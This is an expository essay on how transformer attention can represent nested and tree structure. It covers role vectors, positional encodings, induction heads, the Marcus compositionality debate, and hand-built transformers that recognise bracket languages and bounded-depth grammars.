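In an ordinary transformer, the only label on what a head retrieves is which head retrieved it. *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) replaces these fixed labels with vectors. In its TP-Transformer, each head computes a role vector from the same token as the query, using a fourth learned matrix alongside those for queries, keys and values. The head retrieves a filler by normal softmax attention and multiplies it elementwise by the role vector. This keeps only the diagonal of their outer product, 64 numbers out of 4,096, so the result is no larger than the filler. The layer then adds up the bindings from its heads.

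Schlag and colleagues trained the model on school and university mathematics problems in 56 categories, written out character by character. Interpolation problems resemble the training problems, and extrapolation problems go beyond them.

| Model | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92% | 54.67% |
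| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The full TP-Transformer does best on interpolation, but it is the largest of the four models. Version B, which is slightly smaller than the ordinary transformer, beats it by one point on interpolation and loses by more than one on extrapolation. Version C roughly matches the ordinary transformer with about a third fewer weights. Averaged over all 56 categories, the role vectors help a little at most. They may matter more where expressions are nested. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports about 83 percent for the TP-Transformer and 61 percent for the standard transformer on mixed arithmetic.

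Schlag and colleagues also examined what the roles encoded. They grouped the role vectors that one randomly chosen head in the encoder's last layer produced on 128 mixed arithmetic problems into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. When a fraction was divided by a fraction, the head assigned a numerator role to a number in the denominator of the second fraction, which is correct because dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its inverse. The role therefore depended on the number's place in the nested expression, not just on which side of the nearest division sign it stood. The model learned these roles without labels for them. However, the analysis only examined the vectors after training and did not intervene on them to test whether the model's answers depend on them.

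### Looking for tensor products in ordinary networks

A network with no built-in role vectors might still learn to add up bindings. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested this on recurrent networks in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. An encoder compressed a sequence of up to six digits into one vector, from which a decoder had to reproduce the sequence. They then trained a second model, a tensor product decomposition network, to imitate the encoder. This model could only learn a vector for each digit and each role, add up their tensor products, and apply one linear transformation to the sum. The researchers chose the roles in advance. A digit's role could be, for example, its position from the left, its position from both ends, its place in a tree, or a single role shared by all digits, which ignores order.

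They tested the imitation by substituting it for the original encoder and leaving the decoder unchanged. If the decoder still reproduced the digits, the sum of bindings must have captured what the decoder relied on. This is stronger evidence than a probe because it concerns what the network uses.

For an encoder that read from left to right, roles that counted from both ends worked over 99 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for counting from the left alone and 11 percent for counting from the right alone. Only tree positions could imitate a tree-shaped encoder well. But that encoder received the tree along with the digits, so the result concerns how a network stores a tree it has been given. No scheme fitted a third type of network, which read in both directions and was worse at the task.

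Networks trained on real sentences gave much weaker results. McCoy and colleagues imitated four sentence encoders and checked whether a classifier made the same predictions from the imitations as from the originals. On most tasks, a single role for all words did about as well as any other scheme. The exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another, where tree positions gave 76 percent agreement for one tree-shaped encoder and the single role gave 58 percent. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that these encoders store a bag of words plus some incomplete structure, but say they could also be using untested roles or a code that is not a tensor product.

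None of these networks was a transformer, but McCoy (2025) extends the hypothesis to transformers and multilayer perceptrons. In the task used, an encoder turns a row of numbers such as "16 5 40" into one vector, and a decoder writes them out in reverse, in words, as "forty five sixteen". The decoder must recover each number and its position from the vector, but the positions still form a flat sequence rather than a tree.

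## How an attention head finds a token by position and content

An attention head can follow a link in a tree only if its scores single out the right token. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, and it reflects word order only if the model's design brings position into the calculation. Designers have encoded position in the embeddings, the scores, or the queries and keys.

### Positions in the embeddings

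Vaswani and colleagues gave every position its own vector of sines and cosines. For the token at position t, entries 2c and 2c + 1 of this vector are

sin(tθ) and cos(tθ), where θ = 1/10000^(2c/512)

and c runs from 0 to 255. Each pair of entries behaves like the tip of a clock hand that turns by θ radians with every token. The fastest hand completes a turn in just over six tokens, and the slowest takes about 60,000.

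The model adds the position vector to the embedding before the first layer. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i, pᵢ is its position vector, and A is the product of a head's query and key matrices, the score of token j for token i (before the division by √d) is

(xᵢ + pᵢ) A (xⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = xᵢAxⱼᵀ + xᵢApⱼᵀ + pᵢAxⱼᵀ + pᵢApⱼᵀ

The first term compares the two words, and the last compares their positions. The middle terms mix words and positions. For example, they can increase a certain word's attention to tokens near the start of the text. Training can make any of these terms large or small. The sines and cosines help with the last term because moving k tokens along rotates each sine-cosine pair by the same angle, wherever the move starts. A single matrix can therefore represent "one token back" throughout the text.

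BERT and GPT-2 use a table of learned position vectors instead, with 512 rows in BERT and 1,024 in GPT-2. Vaswani and colleagues had also tried a learned table and got nearly identical translation quality. But a learned table has no vectors for positions beyond its last row, and the model has to learn from examples that position 7 relates to position 6 as position 3 does to position 2.

### Distances in the scores

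Putting "yesterday" at the front of a sentence moves every other word along by one and leaves the links between them as they were. The distance between two tokens is therefore usually more useful than their absolute positions. In 2018, Peter Shaw and colleagues added a learned vector for each distance to the key:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · (kⱼ + aᵢ₋ⱼ) / √d

All distances beyond a chosen limit share one vector. Since the query multiplies the distance vector, the same head can give more weight to different distances for different words.

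A simpler version learns one number for each distance and adds it to the score. A head can then favour the previous token, for example, but it has to do so by the same amount for every word. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) uses this version because it makes a head's behaviour easy to analyse.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Ofir Press and colleagues published in 2021, has nothing to learn about position. It subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

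score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m(i − j)

The slope m is fixed for each head. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. A slope of 1/2 lowers the score of a token ten places back by 5, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 148 compared with an equally good match at distance zero. A slope of 1/256 lowers the score by only 0.04. Some heads therefore concentrate on nearby tokens, and others compare content almost regardless of distance.

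### Rotary encoding

Rotary encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns the queries and keys themselves. It splits each one into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by θ radians for every position. The query of token i turns by iθ and the key of token j by jθ. Turning both arrows by the same amount would not change their dot product, so only the difference between the two turns matters. For one pair,

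score(i, j) = |q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the arrows and φ is the angle from the key to the query before turning. The words determine φ and the lengths, and the distance between the tokens determines the rest.

Suppose θ is 1 radian (about 57 degrees) and a head gives every token the same key, (1, 0), and the same query, (0.54, −0.84). The query starts 1 radian behind the key, so φ is −1. For a token at position 6, the query ends up pointing to 5 radians, exactly where the key of token 5 points. The keys of tokens 6, 4 and 3 point to 6, 4 and 3 radians. The head is therefore tuned to an offset of 1, the previous token:

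| Offset | Score | Score × 10 | Weight after softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 1% |
| 3 | −0.42 | −4.2 | under 0.001% |

The factor of 10 comes from making the query vector ten times as long. Without it, the four attention weights would be much closer together, and the head would return a blend of several tokens' value vectors.

One frequency is enough here only for texts of up to seven tokens. A hand that turns 1 radian per token is almost back where it started after six more tokens, so the score at offset 7 is 0.96. In a text of eight tokens, the weight on the previous token falls to 59 percent, and the token seven places back gets 40 percent. Adding a pair that turns half a radian per token cancels this false match, because the new pair's score at offset 7 is −0.99. With both pairs, and scores again multiplied by 10, the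 previous token gets over 99 percent. But both hands nearly return to their offset-1 positions at offsets 13 and 14, so longer texts need more frequencies. In the standard version, a head with 128 numbers per key has 64 frequencies, and the slowest takes more than 50,000 tokens to complete a turn.

A head can use the fast pairs to pick out a neighbouring token and the slow pairs to find content, such as a noun, wherever it is. A pair that turns 0.0001 radians per token moves by only 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, and the cosine of 0.1 is 0.995, so its contribution to the score hardly depends on distance.

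Most models with published designs used rotary encoding in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. In Gemma 3, the layers that attend only to nearby tokens keep the constant 10,000 in the formula for θ. The layers that attend to the whole text use 1,000,000 instead, which makes the slow pairs rotate even more slowly. Meta's Llama 4 uses rotary encoding in most layers and no positional encoding in the rest. Companies rarely publish such details for their closed models.

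### Position from the mask alone

A layer with no positional encoding can still get position from the causal mask. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text. Suppose a head spreads its weight equally over all the tokens the mask allows, and the value is 1 for this special token and 0 for every other token. The token at position i then receives the average of one 1 and i − 1 zeros, which is 1/i. The feed-forward part can convert this number into other forms for later heads to use.

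The signal gets weaker further into the text. Positions 5 and 6 receive 0.200 and 0.167, but the values for positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only a millionth. A model that used only this average would have difficulty picking out the previous token late in a long text.

### Why a fixed distance cannot find the subject

None of these schemes can locate the subject of a verb by position alone, because a subject phrase can be any length. A head tuned to an offset of 4 finds "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet are", but in "the keys to the cabinet in the hall are" it finds "cabinet".

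Absolute positions don't help either. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "the guard knew the keys are" both have six words and end in "are", but the subject of "are" is the second word in the first example and the fifth in the second. A head whose scores depend only on position produces the same weights for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Adding frequencies to the positional encoding or using a better position table would not change this. The score has to depend on what the tokens are, and a noun's embedding doesn't contain its grammatical role in the sentence. An earlier layer has to write that information into the noun's vector.

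### One head writes, the next one searches

The best-known case of two heads working in sequence is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in small language models. It continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, after "Greta Holm lost the keys. The guard saw Greta", it raises the probability of "Holm".

In the first layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "Holm" then contains both "this is Holm" and "the previous token was Greta". In the second layer, the query at the second "Greta" matches keys that contain "the previous token was Greta". "Holm" has such a key, so the head copies "Holm" to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next word. One layer could not do this in the same way, because the key of "Holm" contains nothing about "Greta" until the first head has run.

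The first step uses position and the second uses content. As a result, the earlier "Greta" can be any distance away.

D'Angelo and colleagues write out the weights for a general version, which compares the last k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens. Their model is a simplified transformer with no feed-forward parts, in which each layer appends its output to a token's vector instead of adding it. The first layer has k heads. Each ignores content and assigns a large positive number to one distance and zero to all others, so the heads copy the tokens one place back, two places back and so on. In the second layer, a single head compares the end of the text with what came before each earlier token. Each match adds β to that token's score. The head then tallies these tokens, weighting each by e to the power of its score.

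Take the sequence A B C D B E A B, with k = 2. The text ends in A B, and the only earlier A B was followed by C. E came after D B, which matches A B in one letter. The other four candidates came after pairs that match in neither letter. With β = 3, the weights before normalising are e⁶ (about 403) for C, e³ (about 20) for E and 1 for each of the others, so C gets 94 percent of the total weight and E gets 5 percent. With β = 1, C gets only 52 percent and E gets 19 percent.

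A large β thus makes the head count exact matches, and a smaller one lets it use partial matches when exact ones are rare. Attention to a beginning-of-sequence token provides another fallback by spreading some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers, including standard ones, on sequences from random processes in which each token depends only on the few before it. They report that these transformers developed the attention patterns the construction predicts. This shows that training can produce the two-step mechanism, but the sequences contain no trees.

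### From "are" to "keys"

The same two steps could find the subject in "the keys to the cabinet are". The example below is invented, uses convenient numbers, and doesn't describe a circuit observed in a trained model.

In the first layer, the query of every noun matches prepositions, and a penalty for distance favours the nearest one. At "cabinet", the head attends to the preposition "to", two places back, and adds a mark meaning "inside a prepositional phrase" to the vector for "cabinet". At "keys", the head can attend only to "the" and "keys" itself. The head's value for words other than prepositions is zero, so "keys" gets no mark.

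In the second layer, the query at "are" adds 6 to the score of any noun and subtracts 6 from the score of any token with the mark. "Keys" scores 6 and every other token scores 0. Softmax gives "keys" about 99 percent of the weight, and the head copies that token's value, including the information that it is plural, to "are".

Without the mark, "keys" and "cabinet" would both score 6 and get about 50 percent of the attention each. A penalty of half a point per token would then give "cabinet" 81 percent and "keys" 18 percent, the kind of error an agreement attractor causes. With the mark, "keys" still gets 96 percent under the same penalty. In "the keys to the cabinet in the hall are", both later nouns have the mark, but "keys" is now seven tokens away and its share drops to 83 percent. A head for this job would do better with a smaller penalty per token, or with the slow pairs of a rotary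 encoding.

A GPT model has to start the search one token earlier, with a query from "cabinet", because it uses the vector there to predict the verb before reading "are".

The illustration works for prepositional phrases but for little else. Neither noun has the mark in "the guard knew the keys are" or "the keys the guard lost are", but the subject of "are" is the nearer noun in the first and the farther noun in the second, so always preferring the nearer or the farther noun gets one of them wrong. The model needs a record that "lost" already has "guard" as its subject. The causal mask keeps information at "lost" from reaching the vector at "guard", which comes earlier, so the record has to be stored at "lost" or a later token. Matching brackets poses the same problem of tracking which openings have already been closed, and researchers have built transformers by hand to solve it.

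### Attention and treelets compared

Attention resembles Marcus's treelets in that both find stored items by content. Beyond that, the parts differ considerably.

| Treelets | Transformer | Consequence for trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A register set holds a fixed code for one element | A token's vector changes from layer to layer | The vector can hold a word's role as well as its identity |
| Prewired pointers connect the register sets | The model computes attention weights anew for each text | Any two tokens can be linked, but the links need not form a tree |
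| A central executive broadcasts a request and selects among the replies | Every token sends out its own query, and softmax blends the replies | Many searches run at once, but a weak match gives a mixture |
| An empty tree-shaped template waits for contents | There is no template | Training has to produce the structure |
| Each fact has its own storage | All heads add their outputs to the same vectors | Different pieces of information can interfere |

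The biggest difference between a treelet and an attention head is that a treelet's pointers always form a tree, but a head's weights may not. The pointers are wired as a tree before the treelet is filled, so its contents can't change that structure. For a nine-word sentence, a dependency tree has eight links between words, while a head without a causal mask produces 81 weights, none of them exactly zero. A word can attend equally to two others, and two words can attend to each other. A researcher therefore has to choose a rule for extracting a tree from the weights.

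Treelets also store facts for the long term, whereas token vectors exist only while the model processes a text. A transformer stores its permanent facts in its weights, and all of them share the same weights, as in the superpositional networks that Marcus criticised in 2001.

On the other hand, Marcus left open how the mind would carry out operations on treelets, whereas attention is itself an operation. The same matrices that determine what a token's vector contains also determine where it goes. A transformer has no correct register set for "keys", so it needs no separate device to place the word. Later layers only need to be able to tell from the vectors that "keys" is the subject.

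### Did transformers supply the wiring Marcus wanted?

In 2019, a blogger argued that transformers vindicated Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. In the book, Marcus rejected only neural networks with very little built-in structure, and he suggested treelets as an example of what to build in. He also surveyed 21 network models of the English past tense and concluded that those closest to implementing rules did best, though their designers sometimes hadn't intended them to implement rules. He cared about whether a network implemented operations on variables, not whether those operations were visible in its design.

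According to the blogger, researchers then followed Marcus's recommendation and developed networks with more specialised wiring, including convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, and the results improved enormously. GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, wrote long, grammatical sentences with their clauses in order. The blogger argues that if writing like this requires compositionality (building the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement), then GPT-2 has it, even if nobody can point to the component responsible. If GPT-2 doesn't have it, then much of what we call language doesn't require it. The blogger considers either conclusion an important discovery.

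Marcus had by then reached a different view. He and Ernest Davis wrote in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?* (2019), a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*, that deep learning "doesn’t really have any direct way of handling compositionality". They argued that it has many isolated features and no structure to connect them. A system could learn that dogs have tails and legs without recognising that a dog is made up of parts. Likewise, given a sentence about how far away the moon is, it would not recognise that some phrases name objects in space and another gives a distance.

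Marcus and Davis's evidence includes a sentence much like the one about the keys: "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays". French has two verbs for "works", *travaille* for people and *fonctionne* for devices. In August 2018, Google Translate used *fonctionne*, which made the telephone the subject. The verb comes one word after "telephone" and eight words after "electrician". By March 2019 the program translated the sentence correctly, but it made the same mistake again when Marcus and Davis left off the full stop, put the sentence in brackets or changed "electrician" to "engineer".

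These variations are better evidence than the original error. "Engineer" occupies the same place in the tree as "electrician", and both words refer to people, so a program that reliably found the subject and used it to choose the verb should have translated both sentences correctly. The right answer in March 2019 depended on details unrelated to the tree. However, the test covered one product at one time, and its unreliable results don't show that the design can't produce reliable ones.

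Transformers have some of the wiring Marcus asked for. The networks that failed to copy 1111 had seen only numbers ending in 0 during training. They had separate connections for each digit, so nothing they learned about the first three applied to the fourth. A transformer that reads each digit as a token comes close to performing an operation on a variable, because it uses the same matrices at every position. If a head has learned to copy a 1 in third place, it can also copy a 1 in fourth place, provided that the positional encoding doesn't interfere.

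But that wiring is general-purpose. It lets any token retrieve information from any other, with no built-in roles, branches or limits on which links can coexist. Marcus wanted a ready-made format for trees, and transformers don't have one. One reader of the essay objected that a transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about its input than a convolutional network. The blogger replied that built-in structure can't be measured as a single quantity, because a convolutional network shares its weights across positions, which suits language, but also combines only neighbouring tokens, which doesn't. That seems right, since a subject and its verb may be far apart. About a year later the blogger still stood by some of the essay's observations, but thought it had left readers with some importantly wrong impressions.

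GPT-2's fluency is also weaker evidence for the wiring than the essay suggests. GPT-2 was far larger than the networks of 2001 and trained on far more text, so the wiring can't be the only reason for its fluency. And most sentences are easy to get right without a tree. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review from the same year as GPT-2, concluded that deep networks can make subtle generalisations that depend on grammar, but that they do not rely on systematic compositional rules. If so, the second half of the dilemma is true. It also means that researchers can't tell which half is true from fluent output alone and have to look inside the network.

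Marcus and Davis are correct that a transformer has no *direct* way to handle compositionality, if that means a component designed for it. But by the standard Marcus set in 2001, this is not a serious objection, because a network can implement an operation without an obvious component for it. Their stronger claim, that deep learning has only isolated features without any structure, doesn't fit transformers. In the illustration above, "cabinet" is marked only because of its relation to "to", and the attention from "are" to "keys" depends on that mark. The formulas allow this, but whether training leads to anything similar, and how reliably, is an open empirical question.

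### Marcus's position in 2026

Marcus now argues mainly for neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with conventional programming. In early 2026, he wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that language models have persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation. He cited a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the best purely neural robot model. On a four-block version, which the hybrid had not seen before, it solved 78 percent of trials and the neural models solved none.

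On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, the software it wraps around its language model for programming tasks. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described a central part of it as a large set of if–then rules with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He took this as confirmation of what he had been saying for 25 years. But that nesting is in the software around the network, so it is not evidence of whether the network represents the nesting in a sentence.

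Marcus's most recent statement comes from an interview published on 7 November 2026, which Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports in Spanish. He said that companies have surrounded their models with traditional programming since late 2023 and don't want to admit it. He called these additions "patches" and said the field has to start from scratch. So he counts the hybrids as evidence for his view but not as the solution.

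The columnist partly agrees. OpenAI got its model to follow an exact output format 93 percent of the time through training alone, and reached 100 percent only by adding a programmed rule that blocked any other format. But OpenAI and Anthropic have written openly about such programming, and the models have also improved. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games the models have not seen, the best score with the same minimal surrounding program rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 81.2 percent in November.

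## Transformers built by hand to follow nested structure

In `( [ ]`, the square bracket is already closed, so if the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must be round. Similarly, in "the keys the guard lost are", "guard" already has its verb, so "are" goes with "keys". Brackets are simple enough that a theorist can choose a transformer's weights by hand and prove that it handles every string in a given class, or prove that no choice of weights would.

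### Attention in very long strings

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer of fixed size can't fully handle brackets nested to arbitrary depth once the strings are long enough.

Part of his proof concerns hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token. Hahn fixes a small fraction of the brackets in a string so that they attract the attention of the first layer's heads, then repeats this for each later layer. The output then depends on only a limited number of the brackets he left free, and that number doesn't grow with the length of the string. The free brackets still determine whether the string is correctly nested, but in a long enough string most of them have no effect on the output, so the transformer must get some strings wrong.

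This argument does not apply to some patterns. To recognise a row of a's followed by equally many b's, a head only has to check for a b in the first half or an a in the second, since either one means the string doesn't match.

With softmax attention, the difficulty is dilution. If all scores lie between −A and A, the most weight that one of n tokens can receive is

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A))

With A = 5, this is 96 percent in a string of 1,000 tokens but only 2 percent in a string of a million. Hahn proves that changing one earlier bracket therefore changes the vector at the end of the string by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Yet changing one bracket from round to square can change which closing bracket must come next. As the strings grow, the model's predictions for the two versions become almost identical, so the best it can do is give each type of closing bracket about the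 same probability.

This limits the model's confidence but not necessarily its accuracy, because a tiny difference between the two vectors might still give the correct bracket a slightly higher score. Hahn couldn't rule this out, and he explains that a proof as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

Both results assume that the number of layers and heads stays fixed while the strings grow. The softmax result also assumes that the weights don't grow and that every step of the calculation is smooth, so that a small change in a vector can't become a large one. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, some transformer gets every string up to that length right, though longer limits may require more heads, more layers or larger weights. Sentences are short, and people also find repeated centre-embedding very hard, so he doesn't regard his proofs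 as conclusive evidence against practical language models.

### Removing one level of brackets per layer

Yao and colleagues limit how deeply brackets can nest but not how long the string can be. Hahn's argument about hard attention then no longer applies, because it requires a language where fixing a small fraction of the symbols can't determine whether the string is correct. With a depth limit of D, a run of D + 1 opening brackets anywhere in the string makes it incorrect.

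One of their constructions is a recogniser, which decides whether a complete string belongs to the bounded Dyck language. It uses hard attention and D + 1 layers. Each token's vector contains a code for the type of bracket, a bit for whether it opens or closes, and its position divided by the length of the string, n. Two further bits start at 0 and record whether the token has been matched with its partner and whether an error has been detected for it.

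In each of the first D layers, one head finds the nearest unmatched token to the left and another finds the nearest unmatched token to the right. The left-hand head gives token j the score

j/n − mⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 if the token already has a partner and 0 if it doesn't. Later tokens score higher, but having a partner costs a full point, which is more than any difference in position can make up. The feed-forward part then compares each token with its nearest unmatched neighbours. If an opening bracket finds a closing bracket of the same type on its right, the two are partners. If the types differ, the string contains an error. If the neighbour is another opening bracket, nothing changes in this layer.

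In `( [ ] ( ) )`, the first layer pairs the square brackets and the inner round brackets. It can't pair the outer brackets yet, because the nearest token to the right of the first `(` is `[`, and the nearest token to the left of the last `)` is another `)`. In the second layer, the heads skip the four tokens already paired and match the outer brackets. The third layer checks the whole string for errors and unmatched tokens. In `( [ ) ]`, by contrast, the first layer compares `[` with `)`, and the network records an error.

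Each layer removes the innermost remaining level of the tree, so in this design the number of layers has to grow with D.

### Counting depth with an average

Yao and colleagues' other construction is a generator with two layers, regardless of D. It reads a string from left to right under a causal mask and predicts which brackets may come next.

In the first layer, a head spreads its weight equally over all the tokens so far. The value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing bracket, so the head returns the depth divided by the number of tokens. Multiplying by the position gives the depth itself. For `( [ ] ( ) )`, leaving out the special token at the start:

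| Position | Bracket | Average so far | Depth | Position of partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | `[` | 1 | 2 | |
| 3 | `]` | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | `(` | 1/2 | 2 | |
| 5 | `)` | 1/5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A closing bracket pairs with the most recent opening bracket on the level it closes. The bracket at position 5 lowers the depth from 2 to 1, so it closes level 2. The brackets at positions 2 and 4 both opened that level, so the bracket at position 5 pairs with the later one, at position 4.

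To predict a closing bracket, a generator must find the opening bracket it would match, which is the latest one whose depth equals the current depth. After position 5 the depth is 1, and the only opening bracket with depth 1 is the `(` at the start, so if the next token is a closing bracket, it must be round. The next token can also be an opening bracket if the depth is below D.

Yao and colleagues use layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed length, to turn each depth d into a direction without multiplying by the position i. For a given depth, the vector (d/i, (D + 2 − d)/i) points the same way at every position, so rescaling removes the dependence on i. For D = 2, the vector for depth 1 points at about 18 degrees and the vector for depth 2 at 45 degrees. The dot product of two rescaled vectors is 1 if the depths are equal and at most about 0.95 if they differ.

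A head in the second layer can then search for the right depth. Its score for token j is

20D² × (dot product of the two arrows) + j/n + 2 if token j is an opening bracket

At position 5 of the example, the head correctly attends to the `(` at position 1, which scores 82.2. The two closing brackets with depth 1 score 80.5 and 80.8, and the opening brackets with depth 2 score about 74.

When two opening brackets have the same depth, their scores differ only in the small term j/n. If the brackets are two places apart in a string of 1,000 tokens, the difference is 0.002. Yao and colleagues treat this as a hard-attention head, which picks the highest score however small the difference. A softmax head would have to multiply its scores by a few thousand to do nearly the same, and by more in longer strings.

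The construction also uses layer normalisation to get around Hahn's dilution result. Layer normalisation can magnify a difference of size 1/n by a factor of about n, which violates Hahn's smoothness assumption. With some extra conditions, such as giving the network the length of the string, the same design can handle unlimited nesting depth, though Yao and colleagues caution that training may not produce it.

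### Memory

A recurrent network can't go back to earlier tokens, so its hidden state has to store every open bracket. John Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020 that the minimum memory this requires is proportional to D log k, where D is the depth limit and k is the number of bracket types. With 128 types and a depth limit of 15, the state has to hold up to 15 seven-bit codes. The two-layer transformer needs memory proportional to log k for each token, because it can look back at the open bracket.

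However, the transformer has to keep the vectors of all n tokens, and its running time usually grows with the square of n, while a recurrent network's grows in proportion to n. The transformer also needs a precision proportional to log n bits to tell n positions apart, while Hewitt's network uses a fixed number of bits per number. Yao and colleagues prove that no hard-attention network can work with substantially less precision than this transformer, even when D is only 2.

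They also trained networks to test whether the advantage appears in practice. On strings with eight bracket types and a depth limit of ten, a two-layer transformer passed 95 percent accuracy on closing brackets with vectors of 30 numbers, while an LSTM needed 50. Across 16 combinations of bracket types and depth limits, the transformers stayed above 94 percent on strings longer than any in training, while the LSTMs fell below 80 percent with many bracket types and deep nesting. None of these networks had more than 50 numbers per vector, so the results are weak evidence about LSTMs with plenty of memory.

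How well the models generalised to longer strings depended on the positional encoding. Yao and colleagues trained on strings of up to 700 tokens and tested on strings of 701 to 1,400. They encoded each position as sines and cosines, as a learned vector, or as a single number, the position divided by 6,000. Models with at least two layers reached near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths with all three encodings, but on the longer strings they did so only with the single number. Training had not included the learned vectors or the sines and cosines for positions beyond 700.

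The experiment changed both the positional encoding and how the models combined it with the embeddings, though, so either difference could have helped. The models added the sines and cosines or the learned vectors to the embeddings, but kept the single number in an entry of its own. The single number may also suit brackets better than text. When Yao and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles, it did slightly worse than the learned table, with a validation loss of 1.55 against 1.31.

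### One head for every shape of tree

In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) build a transformer for languages without visible openers and closers. It works out the tree from the rules of a grammar. The grammar can't be recursive, meaning that no symbol can contain another copy of itself, and every path from the start symbol down to a word must have exactly d steps. The rules for "the keys to the cabinet" are recursive, so they would qualify only if they were rewritten with a maximum depth and separate symbols for each level.

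Such a grammar produces a finite number of sentences, so a large enough network could memorise them all. Nandakumar and colleagues show that a transformer needs far fewer neurons if it builds the tree instead.

Attention in this construction depends only on position and uses no queries, keys or softmax. Each head has a fixed table that lists, for every position, the positions it collects information from. Which tokens belong together depends on the tree, so each layer has one head for every possible tree shape, meaning the tree's branching without its labels.

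Suppose the words so far fit the shape that one attention head is built for. In the first layer, this head collects the words of each lowest-level phrase. The feed-forward part then uses a lookup table of the grammar's rules to find the symbol that can produce them. For example, a determiner and a noun might make a noun phrase. In the next layer, the head for the same shape combines these symbols into larger phrases, and so on up the tree. After d such layers, another 5d + 7 feed-forward layers work back down the tree, determining which symbol can come next at each level and finally which words can come next.

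In one example with d = 3 and a vocabulary of ten words, the first seven words of a sentence form one complete phrase at the level below the sentence, one complete smaller phrase and the first word of another. The rules then allow only one continuation at each of the two upper levels, but two possible next words.

The number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar, whereas a 2023 construction by Zhao and colleagues needs more layers as the sentence gets longer, and sentence length can grow exponentially with depth. The problem is the width, because each of the final feed-forward layers has up to 4cBM² neurons, where c is the number of tree shapes, B is the largest number of symbols on the right-hand side of a rule, and M is the largest number of rules at any level.

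This is very efficient when all the sentences share one tree shape, because one head per layer is enough. Nine positions with ten possible words each could give up to a billion such sentences. But each shape needs its own head in every layer, and the number of shapes can grow extremely fast with depth. If every node can have two or three children, there are 12 shapes of depth 2, 1,872 of depth 3 and about 6.6 billion of depth 4. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't give tight bounds for real text such as the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-annotated trees.

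Attention by position alone can represent trees, but this construction needs a separate head for each possible tree because it fixes the links in advance. "The keys are" and "the keys to the cabinet are" have different shapes, so they need different heads, even though "are" links to "keys" in both. The proof shows only that this many heads are enough, so a design with fewer might exist. The depth-matching head of Yao and colleagues, by contrast, can handle bracket strings of any shape up to depth D, because its queries and keys depend on which brackets came before.

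### Cutting the tree in the middle

Neither Yao and colleagues nor Nandakumar and colleagues cover every context-free language, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't handle them all. Deciding whether a nested Boolean formula is true is a context-free problem, and under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for formulas of every length.

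*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can recognise any context-free language if its computation grows with the length of the text, N. The transformer repeats a block of layers, with the same weights each time, and uses blank padding tokens after the text as extra working space. A number of repetitions proportional to log N is enough, so doubling the length of the text adds only a constant number of repetitions.

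Standard parsing methods build a tree from the bottom up by joining neighbouring phrases. They record each phrase as an item, a claim such as "words 4 and 5 form a noun phrase". If word 3 is a preposition, the parser can combine it with that item to conclude that words 3 to 5 form a prepositional phrase. Building the tree this way takes at least as many rounds as the tree has levels. In a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet in the hall of the house", each new noun phrase can sit inside the previous one, so the number of levels can grow in proportion to the number of words.

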